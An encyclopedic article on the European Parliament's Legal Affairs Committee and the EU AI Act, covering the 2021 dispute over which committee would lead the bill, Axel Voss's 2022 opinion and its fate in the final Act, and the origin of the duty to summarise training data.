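# The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) and the AI Act

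## The 2021 dispute over which committee would lead the AI Act

The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) is responsible for civil and commercial law, company law and intellectual property. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. JURI sought to lead the Parliament's work on the bill, but the committees for the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and for civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) led it jointly instead. JURI sent them an opinion in September 2022. In 2026 it dealt with AI again, in a resolution on copyright and an opinion on amending the Act.

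### How the Parliament shares out a bill

The Commission proposed sorting AI systems by risk. It wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing would count as "high-risk". Their providers would have to document them, design them for human oversight and put them through a conformity assessment before selling them. The main duty for chatbots and deepfakes was disclosure. The proposal contained no rules on copyright or general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products.

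A proposal like the AI Act becomes law once the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agree on one text. They usually negotiate that text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. The committee responsible, or lead committee, does most of the Parliament's work on the proposal. The choice of committee matters because one of its members, the rapporteur, drafts the report with amendments, seeks a majority for it and then negotiates in the trilogues.

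The Parliament's President refers each bill to a committee and announces the referral in plenary, the sitting of all members. When committees disagreed about a referral in 2021, the Conference of Committee Chairs recommended a solution, and the Conference of Presidents (the President and the political group leaders) made the decision.

Under Parliament's rules for the 2019–2024 term, a committee that did not lead a bill could still propose amendments to it. Under Rule 56, it could submit them in an opinion, and the lead committee was free to vote them down. Rule 57 gave more power to associated committees, a status available when a bill fell almost equally within several committees' remits or had parts belonging to different ones. Where an associated committee had exclusive competence over a provision, the lead committee had to accept its amendments without a vote. If it did not, the associated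 committee could table them directly in plenary. Where competence was shared, the lead committee could reject an amendment, but the associated committee could then table it in plenary. Rule 58 also allowed two or more committees to lead a bill together, with a single report and a joint vote.

Exclusive competence was a strong but limited right. A majority in plenary could still reject the amendments, and the lead committee's rapporteur still handled the trilogues.

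JURI's responsibility for copyright played little visible part in 2021 but a large one later, because of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which JURI had steered through the Parliament with the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss as rapporteur. Article 4 allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns, trends or correlations) and to keep the copy for as long as the analysis requires. Rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, in machine-readable form for online content. Article 3 contains a separate exception, with no opt-out, for scientific research by research organisations, libraries, museums and similar institutions. Developers copy works in very large numbers to train AI models and rely on Article 4 when they do so in the EU, but many rights holders deny that Article 4 covers this copying.

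### JURI's reports of October 2020

JURI had worked on AI before there was a bill. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that in the autumn of 2020 the committee approved three reports on AI, covering ethics, civil liability and intellectual property. All three were own-initiative reports, which are non-binding resolutions that a committee drafts without a Commission proposal. The reports on ethics and liability were also legislative initiatives, in which the Parliament asks the Commission to propose a law because it cannot propose one itself. The full Parliament adopted all three on 20 October.

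The ethics report mattered most for what followed. Its rapporteur, the Spanish Social Democrat Ibán García del Blanco, attached a complete draft regulation. According to Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), high-risk technologies would have to be assessed against the draft's obligations, and those that passed would receive a "European certificate of ethical compliance". Renew Europe, the Parliament's liberal group, welcomed this risk-based approach in the same statement. The Commission's bill of April 2021 had the same broad design. In the fifth recital, one of the explanatory clauses before the articles, the Commission presented the bill as protecting ethical principles "as specifically requested by the European Parliament", and a footnote cited the resolution that JURI had drafted. The lead committees' May 2023 report on the AI Act prints this recital beside the Parliament's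 changes to it (European Parliament, 2023).

The other two reports gave JURI a weaker claim to the bill because the Commission left their subjects out of its proposal. Voss had written the one on liability for damage caused by AI systems, and the French liberal Stéphane Séjourné had written the one on intellectual property.

### Five committees and one bill

The best account of the dispute comes from IMCO, one of the parties. Its coordinators, who manage the committee's business for the political groups, kept a list of "conflicts with other committees". The list appears in English at the back of the Danish edition of the minutes of 8 November 2021, the European Parliament's *Protokol Mødet den 8. november 2021* (2021). The June referral had gone to IMCO alone. LIBE then decided to request a joint lead under Rule 58, and the culture committee (CULT) asked for association under Rule 57. JURI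 and the industry committee (ITRE) each decided "to challenge the lead". IMCO's chair wrote to the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs to answer all these claims and keep the lead, and negotiations between the committees ended without agreement.

It is unclear whether JURI wanted to replace IMCO as lead committee or share the lead with it. Unlike LIBE's request, JURI's did not cite a rule number, which suggests that it wanted the lead itself, though it may have been willing to accept less. Neither IMCO's minutes nor the plenary minutes of December give JURI's grounds, even though IMCO did note other committees' arguments in disputes over other bills. The list for January 2022, for example, includes CULT's argument for a share in a law on political advertising, which was based on its responsibility for audiovisual media. JURI's reasoning on the AI Act has to be reconstructed from its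 earlier reports and its remit.

On 8 October 2021 the committee chairs recommended that JURI lead jointly with IMCO. LIBE was to have only shared competences as an associated committee. The political leaders turned this round in December, as IMCO's next list shows, in the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 25 januari 2022* (2022):

| Committee | Request | Committee chairs' recommendation, 8 October 2021 | Political leaders' decision, December 2021 |
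| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMCO | Keep the sole lead | Joint lead with JURI | Joint lead with LIBE |
| JURI | Challenge to IMCO's lead | Joint lead with IMCO | Associated, exclusive and shared competences |
| LIBE | Joint lead | Associated, shared competences | Joint lead with IMCO |
| ITRE | Challenge to IMCO's lead | Associated, exclusive and shared competences | Associated, exclusive and shared competences |
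| CULT | Association | Associated, shared competences | Associated, shared competences |

JURI and LIBE changed places between October and December, and the only other position that changed was IMCO's choice of partner. The recommendation does not seem to have calmed the dispute. Six days later, *AI regulation* (2021), an article from the German policy-briefing publisher Table.Media, described a supposed solution, presumably the chairs' plan, that appeared to be rekindling the conflict. IMCO expected the Conference of Presidents to decide on 18 November, but the decision came only on the evening of 1 December, after seven months of dispute by Table.Media's count, again under the heading *AI regulation* (2021). IMCO's list contains the result but no reason for it.

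### Which date is right

Official papers give different dates for the final decision. IMCO and the press dated it to 1 December, and the lead committees' report gives the same date for the appointment of the two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei for IMCO and Dragoş Tudorache for LIBE. The European Parliament's plenary minutes of 16 December, *Notulen van de vergadering van donderdag 16 december 2021* (2021), date the Conference of Presidents' decision to 8 December. The group leaders probably struck the deal on 1 December and formally adopted it a week later along with other referrals. The plenary heard of it on 16 December.

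A stranger date stands on the last pages of JURI's own opinion, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022). On its procedure page IMCO and LIBE both appear as committees responsible, announced in plenary on 7 June 2021, as if LIBE had led from the start. It had not. On 16 December the Parliament recorded the pair under "changes to referrals", and a change would have been unnecessary if LIBE had already been in the lead. The form apparently combines the committees responsible at the time of printing with the date on which the plenary first heard of the bill. The later step has a line of its own further down the same page: "Rule 58 – Joint committee procedure", 16 December 2021. JURI's two dates follow the same pattern, with 7 June for its role as an opinion-giving committee and 16 December for its associated status. (IMCO's list has 8 June for the original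 referral, a discrepancy of one day that changes nothing.)

### What JURI received

IMCO's list describes JURI's new position as "Rule 57+", with exclusive and shared competences. The plus sign was the committees' own shorthand for additions to the ordinary rule. In January 2022 the same list included an opinion on industrial policy "under Rule 56+", for which the opinion rapporteurs were also invited to the lead committee's hearings and to its meetings with the other groups' negotiators. JURI's additions were probably similar, but the list doesn't specify them.

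For the exact provisions, the evidence is second-hand. The plenary minutes of 16 December contain only the committees and the rule numbers, and the procedure page of the lead report adds only a date. In March 2022 Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) reported that JURI had exclusive competence in areas such as transparency requirements and human oversight. The fullest list comes from a law firm. In an overview dated April 2023, Taylor Wessing's *KI-VO* (2023), JURI has four articles of the Commission's proposal to itself:

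- Article 13, on the information that providers of high-risk systems owe to users.
- Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems.
- Article 52, on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or looking at a deepfake.
- Article 69, on voluntary codes of conduct.

ITRE was responsible for Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 55, on help for small firms. The two accounts agree where they overlap. The list is credible, but it comes from a law firm's summary rather than the Parliament's decision.

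If it is right, JURI had exclusive say over four articles, which covered two of the central duties for high-risk systems and most of what an ordinary user of AI would notice of the Act. It had no exclusive say over the prohibitions, the list of high-risk uses or enforcement. None of its four articles dealt with copyright, so its special status gave it no control over the rules on training data that were added to the bill later.

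### Who had the better claim

JURI would have led if earlier work had decided the matter, because it was the only committee that had already written a draft AI regulation that the Commission then cited. The Parliament's list of committee responsibilities, Annex VI to its rules, also assigned JURI "ethical questions related to new technologies", although in association with other committees. The committee chairs, who regularly dealt with such disputes, ranked JURI's claim above LIBE's.

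The bill's content supports JURI's claim to lead less than IMCO's or LIBE's. The bill is largely product-safety law, with conformity assessments, technical standards and market surveillance, which IMCO ordinarily handles. The Commission based it on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, on the internal market, and Article 16, on the protection of personal data. Article 16 covered only the limits on police use of real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. Those limits fall within LIBE's field, as do border control, asylum and policing, which make up much of the high-risk list. JURI's field had no comparable place in the bill because the Commission had left out liability and intellectual property.

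The legal basis alone would not have justified giving LIBE half the lead, since only a narrow part of the bill rested on Article 16. The chairs may have reasoned this way when they proposed only association for LIBE. LIBE's better argument was political: the hardest questions in the bill concerned what the state may do to people with AI. On balance, the December outcome fitted the bill better than the October recommendation did, even if it passed over the committee with the longest record. The lead committees then improved that fit in their 2023 report. They deleted the sentence that confined Article 16 to biometric identification and added a recital basing the regulation on data protection more generally, on the ground that AI often processes personal data. A joint lead of IMCO and JURI might well have kept that sentence.

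Members may also have wanted the AI Act for the profile and power it would bring. A few days before the settlement, Table.Media's column *Apéro* (2021) observed that members fight over reports for these reasons, and that expertise often does not come first. The remark was general and is not evidence of what the group leaders discussed on 1 December. But they did overrule the committee chairs, and they published no reasons in the minutes.

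### Seven months, and the rules since 2024

The seven-month figure runs from the Commission's proposal to the December agreement. Counted from the June referral, the delay was just under six months, including a summer recess. Substantive work began on 25 January 2022, when IMCO and LIBE questioned Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy, for two and a half hours, as Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022) reported. The two committees adopted their report on 11 May 2023, so the months before the agreement made up a little under a third of the time between the Commission's proposal and the committee vote. Rapporteurs would have needed some of those months anyway to read, consult and wait for translations, so the net loss was smaller, though nobody can say by how much.

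Disputes of this kind were common. In the same autumn, IMCO was contesting the lead on bills about foreign subsidies and digital identity, and the economic committee was challenging it over consumer credit. The subsidies dispute ended on 20 October, with the trade committee in the lead, and the digital identity dispute ended on 8 December. The AI Act dispute was among the slower ones to be settled, and more committees claimed the lead than in most.

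Journalists also used the AI Act as their example of a committee dispute. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) opened with it as a case that should not be repeated. In January 2023 the Parliament set up a working group on reform, and new rules took effect on 16 July 2024. There is no evidence that the AI Act in particular caused the change, and the other disputes of 2021 would have given the Parliament the same reason to act.

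*The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure*, a briefing by Mańko for the Parliament's research service, describes the present system. The President refers a bill to one committee or to up to three acting jointly. A committee or political group that objects has two weeks to challenge the referral and must give written reasons and a detailed alternative based on the list of responsibilities. If no one challenges the referral in that time, it becomes final. If someone does, the Conference of Presidents may ask the committee chairs for a recommendation, and it decides at its next meeting if the recommendation arrives at least a week before. For bills that concern more than three committees, the Parliament can set up a temporary committee as a last resort.

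In 2025, committees fought over who would lead the amendments to the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* that the dispute had ended by mid-December, with IMCO and LIBE again sharing the lead. JURI could no longer be an associated committee, as it had been in 2021, because the reform had abolished that status. A committee outside the lead can now send only an ordinary opinion. The lead committee may reject every amendment in that opinion, but the other committee may then table the rejected amendments in plenary.

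## The 2022 opinion drafted by Axel Voss

On 10 January 2022, JURI appointed Axel Voss rapporteur for its opinion, less than a month after the plenary was told of the committee's new status. Voss, a member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was also drafting the report of the Parliament's special committee on AI. That committee adopted it on 22 March by 25 votes to two, according to Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss’ report adopted in European Parliament committee*.

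### From draft to vote

Voss began by inviting recommendations from businesses and the public, as Kohne, Arlington and colleagues (2022) reported in early February in *Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. An EU catalogue dates the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) to 2 March. By the end of that month members had tabled some 600 amendments. One volume of them, the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), starts at recital 1 with number 310, so Voss's own draft probably contained amendments 1 to 309.

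The members wanted quite different laws. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green, proposed calling the regulation a "minimum" framework, so that governments could go further to protect rights and freedoms. Three far-right members wanted governments to be able to restrict AI that threatened national sovereignty. Four Social Democrats, including Ibán García del Blanco, who had drafted JURI's 2020 ethics report, wanted to base the law on ethical principles.

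Voss explained his aims to the committee on 28 March, in a debate covered by Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament*. He wanted to keep the high-risk category small and exclude "traditional systems" from the definition of AI. He worried about duplication with other EU laws on digital services, data and cybersecurity. He also wanted liability rules early, and called the Commission's plan to propose some later that year "too late" because he saw little sense in settling the requirements for AI before liability.

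Voss argued that developers cannot build unbiased AI without good data, and he questioned how the Act would fit with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In the sharpest reported objection, Pascal Durand, speaking for his Renew colleague Karen Melchior, replied that the draft went against trustworthy AI by opening citizens' data without their consent. The adopted opinion leaves Article 10, on the data used to build high-risk systems, as the Commission wrote it. Its version of Article 52 would have required anyone using a permitted emotion-recognition system to get people's consent before processing their data. Melchior and Durand both voted for the opinion.

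JURI adopted the opinion on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to 1, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022) reported. Members of five political groups supported it, from the Greens to the far-right Identity and Democracy, and Cornelia Ernst of The Left voted against it. The European Parliament published the text, which contains 154 amendments, a week after the vote.

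Voss achieved only part of what he had asked for in March. The opinion proposes no changes to the definition of AI, the list of high-risk uses in Annex III or the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, possibly because the committees' agreement of December 2021 had left those provisions to other committees. It would have reduced duplication, however. Providers that already had to manage risks under another EU law could have covered the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure (Article 9), and they would not have had to report a serious incident twice (Article 62). The opinion contains no general liability regime. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability three weeks after the vote and withdrew it in 2025.

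### Requests that widened protection

The Commission's bill put duties on companies and authorities but gave no rights to the people affected by their systems. JURI wanted to add several. Under its proposed Article 69a, anyone who believed that a provider or user had breached their rights could complain to a supervisory authority, which would have to give a preliminary response within three months and a decision within six. ("User" meant the business or authority using a system, which the final Act calls a "deployer".) Article 69b would have let them go to court if the authority failed to act.

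Under Article 69c, a person would have a right to an explanation if a provider or user based a decision on an AI system's output and the decision had legal effects that the person considered harmful. The explanation would accompany the decision and cover the system's role, the main parameters and the input data. The right would apply to every AI system under the regulation, not only to high-risk ones. In recital 80a, JURI acknowledged that some systems cannot explain a decision beyond the initial input data, and asked only that they state this clearly.

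Article 4a was meant to give all AI systems a common ethical basis. It listed six principles:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being

The first paragraph of Article 4a required all operators to respect the principles, but the second weakened this obligation considerably. For high-risk systems, complying with the Act's existing requirements would be enough, and for all others the committee only "strongly encouraged" voluntary application. The law firm Burges Salmon noted this weakness in *EU AI Act proposed amendments by the EU Committee on Legal Affairs* and questioned what effect a voluntary code would have. It also pointed to a possible inconsistency, because "transparency" in Article 4a included traceability, which the bill treated separately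 under record-keeping.

Article 4b, on AI literacy, was more concrete. It would have required providers and users to ensure that staff working with AI systems understood them well enough, taking into account the staff's training and the people on whom the systems were used. Governments and the EU would have promoted such knowledge among the public.

JURI also wanted a stronger European AI Board (Articles 56 to 59a). The Commission had proposed an advisory body that it would chair. JURI's version would have had legal personality, its own secretariat and a co-chair from the member states. When national authorities disagreed seriously about a cross-border case, the lead authority would refer it to the Board, which would issue a binding decision within three months. This arrangement resembles the GDPR's.

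One of the boldest amendments would have deleted the Commission's exemption for systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The opinion gives no reason for the deletion. The final Act kept the exemption and extended it to defence and national security.

### Requests that lightened duties

The opinion proposed three new exemptions in Article 2 that would narrow the regulation's scope. The regulation would not affect research, testing and development before a system reached the market, as long as the work respected fundamental rights. It would not apply to open-source systems until someone put them into service or supplied them for payment. The rules for high-risk systems would not apply in a "strictly business-to-business environment" if the system posed no risk to health, safety, the environment or fundamental rights.

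The business-to-business exemption was the most doubtful of the three. Under a strict reading of its condition, it would rarely have applied, because a use on the high-risk list nearly always carries some risk. A looser reading would have let sellers of industrial software decide for themselves that the rules did not apply to them. The exemption also depended on who buys a system, which is a poor guide to whom it can harm. Companies buy recruitment software from other companies, for example, but it can harm job applicants.

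JURI's changes to Articles 13 and 14 strengthened some requirements and loosened others. In Article 13, JURI wanted users to know enough about a high-risk system to explain its decisions to the people affected, and the instructions to indicate how far the system itself could explain them. But the instructions would only have to be complete "to the extent possible", and to cover "clearly known" risks where the Commission had written "known". In Article 14, the people overseeing a system would need AI literacy, support and authority, but would have to understand its capacities and limitations only "sufficiently" rather than "fully". The stop button would have to halt the system in a safe state, unless human interference increased the risks or harmed performance.

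That last exception makes sense for a surgical robot or a ventilator, where an abrupt stop may be the most dangerous choice. MedTech Europe (2022), the medical technology trade association, accordingly welcomed the opinion's message on "context-based human oversight". The performance exception is harder to defend, because a provider could invoke it against almost any interruption.

Article 23a divided duties between the maker of a general-purpose system and whoever adapted it. A firm that turned a general speech-recognition system into a tool for ranking emergency calls, for example, would become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. If the system might serve a high-risk use, the original maker would also have to meet the requirements on risk management, data, documentation and accuracy, guard against foreseeable misuse and give the adapter the information it needed. The Commission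 had proposed no duties for such makers. A company that sold an ordinary high-risk system, by contrast, would stop being its provider once another firm substantially modified the system or put its own brand on it.

### What reached the final Act

For JURI's requests to become law, the lead committees had to include them in their text, the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2023), and negotiators then had to keep them in the trilogues.

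| Request | JURI's opinion, 2022 | Lead committees' report, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Users "reasonably understand" how the system works | Identical | Deployers can interpret its output, close to the Commission's bill |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Safe halt, with exceptions | Identical | Safe halt, without the exceptions |
| AI literacy (Article 4b) | Providers and users "promote tools and take measures" | They "take measures" | They take measures "to their best extent" (Article 4) |
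| General principles (Article 4a) | Operators "shall respect" them | Operators "shall make their best efforts" | In recital 27 only |
| Explanation (Article 69c) | For any AI system, given with the decision | For high-risk systems, on request | For most uses listed in Annex III (Article 86) |
| Business-to-business exemption (Article 2) | Included | Absent | Absent |

The lead committees undoubtedly copied JURI's text for Articles 13 and 14. Their report replaces "user" with "deployer" in its definitions and most other provisions, but these two articles still say "users". They also repeat JURI's slips, including a missing "can" in the first paragraph of Article 14 and a stray comma in the clause on the stop button. JURI's exclusive competence would explain the copying.

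That protection ended in the trilogues. Article 13 largely returned to the Commission's wording, which requires instructions to be complete and to cover "known" risks rather than "clearly known" ones. The Act kept a reduced form of JURI's idea that the instructions should deal with explanation. It kept more of JURI's Article 14, including the safe halt and the requirement that the two people who confirm a biometric identification have "the necessary competence, training and authority", a phrase from the opinion.

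AI literacy is JURI's clearest success outside those two articles. The Act's definition closely follows recital 14b of the opinion, and Article 4 repeats most of the second paragraph of Article 4b, including the list of things to consider about staff. A change of wording also shows that the text reached the Act through the lead committees. JURI wrote of the "environment" in which people would use a system, and the lead committees changed this to "context", the word used in the Act. The negotiators softened the duty by adding "to their best extent", and the EU changed it again in 2026.

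JURI's article required respect for six general principles. The lead committees weakened this to a requirement to make best efforts and added that the article created no new obligations. The final Act moved the principles to recital 27, which has no binding force of its own. The recital also lists accountability as a seventh principle, but it defines only JURI's six, in almost the same words as JURI's article.

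The right to an explanation became binding law, but in a much narrower form. Article 86 covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and places the duty on the deployer alone. It omits JURI's references to input data and "socio-economic well-being". Article 85 keeps a right to complain but drops the deadlines of three and six months. The Board in the final Act advises and coordinates but cannot issue binding decisions.

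The business-to-business exemption disappeared before the trilogues. The lead committees instead spared harmless systems by treating a use listed in Annex III as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. Article 6 of the Act contains a version of this test, which is the better rule because it depends on what a system may do to people rather than on who buys it. The other two exemptions survived in some form. The research exemption is close to JURI's text, though the lead committees excluded testing in real-world conditions from it.

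### Why shared wording is not proof

Outside Articles 13 and 14, a shared phrase shows that two texts are related but not which one influenced the other. Members moved between the committees. Five of the 17 who voted for JURI's opinion also voted for the lead committees' report in May 2023, and Ernst voted against both. Four other committees also sent opinions.

For Recital 3, García del Blanco and three colleagues had proposed in JURI that AI brings benefits "if developed in accordance with relevant ethical principles". The opinion changed "ethical" to "general" and added a reference to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The lead committees' report has nearly the same clause, which may have come from the opinion. But two of the proposal's four signatories, René Repasi and Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, also voted on the lead report and could have brought the idea themselves.

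The Council's drafts, which had circulated for months before JURI voted, are another possible source. The Council's position of December 2022 also has an Article 23a with the same title as JURI's, and the fourth paragraph of its Article 14 has a similar opening.

Voss also proposed changes to the Act outside JURI. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page on a website that tracks the Parliament's work, lists 491 amendments with his name on them, including a long series tabled in IMCO and LIBE on 13 June 2022. In that series, he sought to keep transparent statistical techniques such as logistic regression outside the definition of AI and to take fraud detection out of the high-risk category, aims that are missing from JURI's opinion. Some of his text reached the lead report without passing through JURI's opinion. The report's recital 3a, on a "predictable and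 proportionate environment for low-risk industrial solutions", is close to one of his amendments.

Voss probably also negotiated the Act for the EPP in LIBE as a shadow rapporteur, the member who represents a political group in talks on a report. The number of his amendments suggests this role but does not establish it, because any member may table amendments in a committee. He is not among the members who voted on the lead report, but that does not rule out the role. His influence on the Act cannot always be separated from JURI's using the drafts.

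### Copyright in the opinion

JURI asked for little on copyright, even though it is the committee responsible for intellectual property. Recital 28 of the draft Act lists the fundamental rights to consider when classifying a system as high-risk, and JURI proposed adding the "right to protection of intellectual property", education, gender equality and cultural diversity. Recital 48 of the final Act includes all of these except cultural diversity.

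The other request concerned deepfakes. Under JURI's Article 52(3a), the makers of an evidently creative, satirical or fictional work could disclose its artificial content in a way that did not spoil the display of the work. They would also disclose "the applicable copyrights, where relevant". Article 50 of the final Act keeps this lighter disclosure in similar words but drops the reference to copyright.

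Elsewhere, the opinion protected the intellectual property of AI companies. Article 23a allowed a provider to respect "its own intellectual property rights or trade secrets" when it passed information to the next provider. No amendment required developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. The opinion's definition of general-purpose AI included systems that generate audio or video, but JURI treated them as a problem of labelling and of shared responsibility between companies. JURI voted twelve weeks before ChatGPT was released, and the duty to summarise training data came later.

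## How the duty to summarise training data entered the Act

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor JURI's opinion contained such a duty. The lead committees added a first version in spring 2023 while finishing their report, and the trilogue negotiators rewrote it that December.

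### A late addition in April 2023

The demand for disclosure arose from a weakness in the opt-out from text and data mining. Rights holders can forbid mining, but they cannot check whether a developer respected their wishes unless the developer reveals its training data. Most large developers did not reveal theirs, though anyone could search the training images of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a Kluwer Copyright Blog post by the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, reports that artists had used the website Have I Been Trained to remove more than a billion artworks from the generator's training set by late April 2023, according to the company behind the site. Authors' and performers' groups were calling for a disclosure duty, as was COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain.

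Mukherjee, Foo and Coulter (2023) reported in *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* on 28 April that negotiators had drafted the disclosure clause within the previous two weeks. Their anonymous source said that some committee members had first wanted a complete ban on using copyrighted material to train generative models, and disclosure was the compromise.

A leaked draft would have required providers of generative AI to supply a "summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". The draft treated generative AI as a type of "foundation model" (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks). The lead committees adopted a text on 11 May that put the duty in Article 28b(4)(c) and required the summary to be "sufficiently detailed", a phrase that remains in the final Act.

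### Who proposed it

Neither the Reuters article nor the lead committees' report names the member who proposed the clause. The sources show only a compromise among IMCO and LIBE negotiators, and they document no role for JURI or for any of its members acting on its behalf.

JURI had finished its opinion seven months before the clause appeared, and as far as is known, its exclusive competence did not cover the new article. Its responsibility for copyright is not evidence that it wrote the clause, though individual members may have helped, since several also sat on the lead committees.

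### Why the copyright-only version was unworkable

Quintais argued that nobody could comply with the leaked clause if it meant an itemised list of protected works and their owners. Copyright arises without registration, so there is no register to consult. The threshold of originality is low enough that copyright covers many ordinary texts and photographs. Ownership can differ from country to country, and the data attached to works often does not identify the owner. Quintais also objected that the members had added the duty at the last minute without assessing its effects, and suggested a duty of good faith or best efforts instead.

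COMMUNIA objected to limiting the duty to copyrighted material. It argued that developers would first have to work out which of their materials were copyrighted, and that people have reasons to want to know about the rest too. It proposed that developers explain how they comply with opt-outs and list the websites and other sources they had copied from.

These objections were stronger against the distinction between protected and unprotected data than against disclosure itself. A developer could have described its sources in general terms, or treated everything as protected, without checking each page. The word "summary" also suggested that such a check was unnecessary. But under the clause, developers still had to guess how thoroughly to separate protected from unprotected data, and they could be penalised for guessing wrong.

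In the autumn of 2023 the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council's meetings, proposed extending the duty to summarise training data beyond copyrighted material. It also wanted providers to show that they had taken adequate measures to respect opt-outs. Both ideas went into the agreement of 8 December 2023.

| Text | Who must disclose | What they must disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Nobody | Nothing |
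| Leaked Parliament draft, April 2023 | Providers of generative AI | A summary of the use of copyrighted training data |
| Article 28b(4)(c), May 2023 | Providers of generative AI | A "sufficiently detailed" summary of the same |
| Article 53(1)(d), final Act | All providers of general-purpose AI models | A "sufficiently detailed" summary of all training content, on an official template |

Paul Keller called the new scope a clear improvement, arguing on the Kluwer Copyright Blog (*A first look at the copyright relevant parts*) that different standards for protected and public-domain material would have been unworkable.

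### The copyright policy and the recitals

Besides the summary, the final Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology (Article 53(1)(c)). Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements, but not from these two.

The law leaves the content of the policy fairly open, but a voluntary code of practice is more specific. Its signatories commit to using crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers may not visit. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for general-purpose models, supervises compliance with Article 53 whether or not a provider has signed the code, according to the Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament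 non-legislative resolution on copyright*.

Three recitals explain the two duties. Recital 105 connects training with the text and data mining exception. If a rights holder has opted out, a provider needs permission to mine the work. Keller thought this reference should end the argument over whether the exception covers AI training, but the argument continued and has since reached the EU's Court of Justice in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google.

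Recital 106 extends the duty to have a copyright policy to every provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the copying for its training took place. A company that trains a model in California, where it believes American law allows the copying, must still have a policy that respects European opt-outs if it sells the model in the EU. The stated purpose is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU through lower copyright standards elsewhere.

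This claim is unusual because each country's copyright law normally governs only copying within its borders. COMMUNIA understood why legislators wanted the same requirements for every model sold in the EU, but doubted that they could apply EU copyright law to copying abroad without an international agreement. Keller considered the rule necessary, though he noted that it could be read as widening copyright through a recital in a law on another subject.

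The claim is easier to defend as a condition for selling a product than as a rule of copyright. The AI Office can demand a policy from anyone who sells in the EU. A rights holder probably cannot use recital 106 to make copying in California an infringement in Europe, since a recital is not binding and the Act leaves copyright law unchanged. A provider could even argue that a policy to comply with EU copyright law need not cover copying to which that law does not apply.

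*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), in the Google case, examines whether EU law can protect against training abroad. He also considers the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible. His opinion does not bind the Court, but if the judges agree that the questions are inadmissible, they may leave the matter open.

Under Recital 107, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. It could do so, for example, by listing the main datasets and describing the other sources in narrative form.

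### The dispute over "sufficiently detailed"

The wording of recital 107 became more favourable to developers between the leaked agreement and the final law. The version that Keller and COMMUNIA quoted in December 2023 called for a summary "comprehensive in its scope". In the final recital, this became "generally comprehensive", and the sentence opens with the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

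Developers had commercial and legal reasons to avoid a detailed summary. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. A competitor that knew which sources a developer had chosen, and in what proportions, could copy the mix. A detailed summary could also serve as evidence in a copyright lawsuit, which gave rights holders a reason to want one.

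Many rights holders wanted itemised lists of works, a demand that JURI took up in 2026. COMMUNIA, an open-knowledge group, thought listing every item in a dataset would be impractical and would not help anyone check whether a developer had respected opt-outs or had lawful access to its sources. Open Future, a European think tank that also promotes open knowledge, pressed instead for exact figures on the size and composition of datasets.

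The AI Office consulted on the template from July to September 2024 and received more than 430 responses. It then took comments from 111 organisations and others on a first outline. It also discussed the draft with a Parliament working group belonging to IMCO and LIBE. JURI does not appear in the Commission's account of how it prepared the template.

### The template of July 2025

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) appeared on 24 July, nine days before the duty took effect. It covers all stages of training, from the first pass over the data to later fine-tuning. The amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

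| Source | What the provider must disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether such licences exist, and for what kind of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages scraped by or for the provider | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, collection period, types of content and the largest domains |
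| Users' data | Whether the provider trained on it, and which services it came from |
| Output of other AI models | The models that produced it |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text or images, that the provider used. The template also has a section on how the provider respects opt-outs and removes illegal content.

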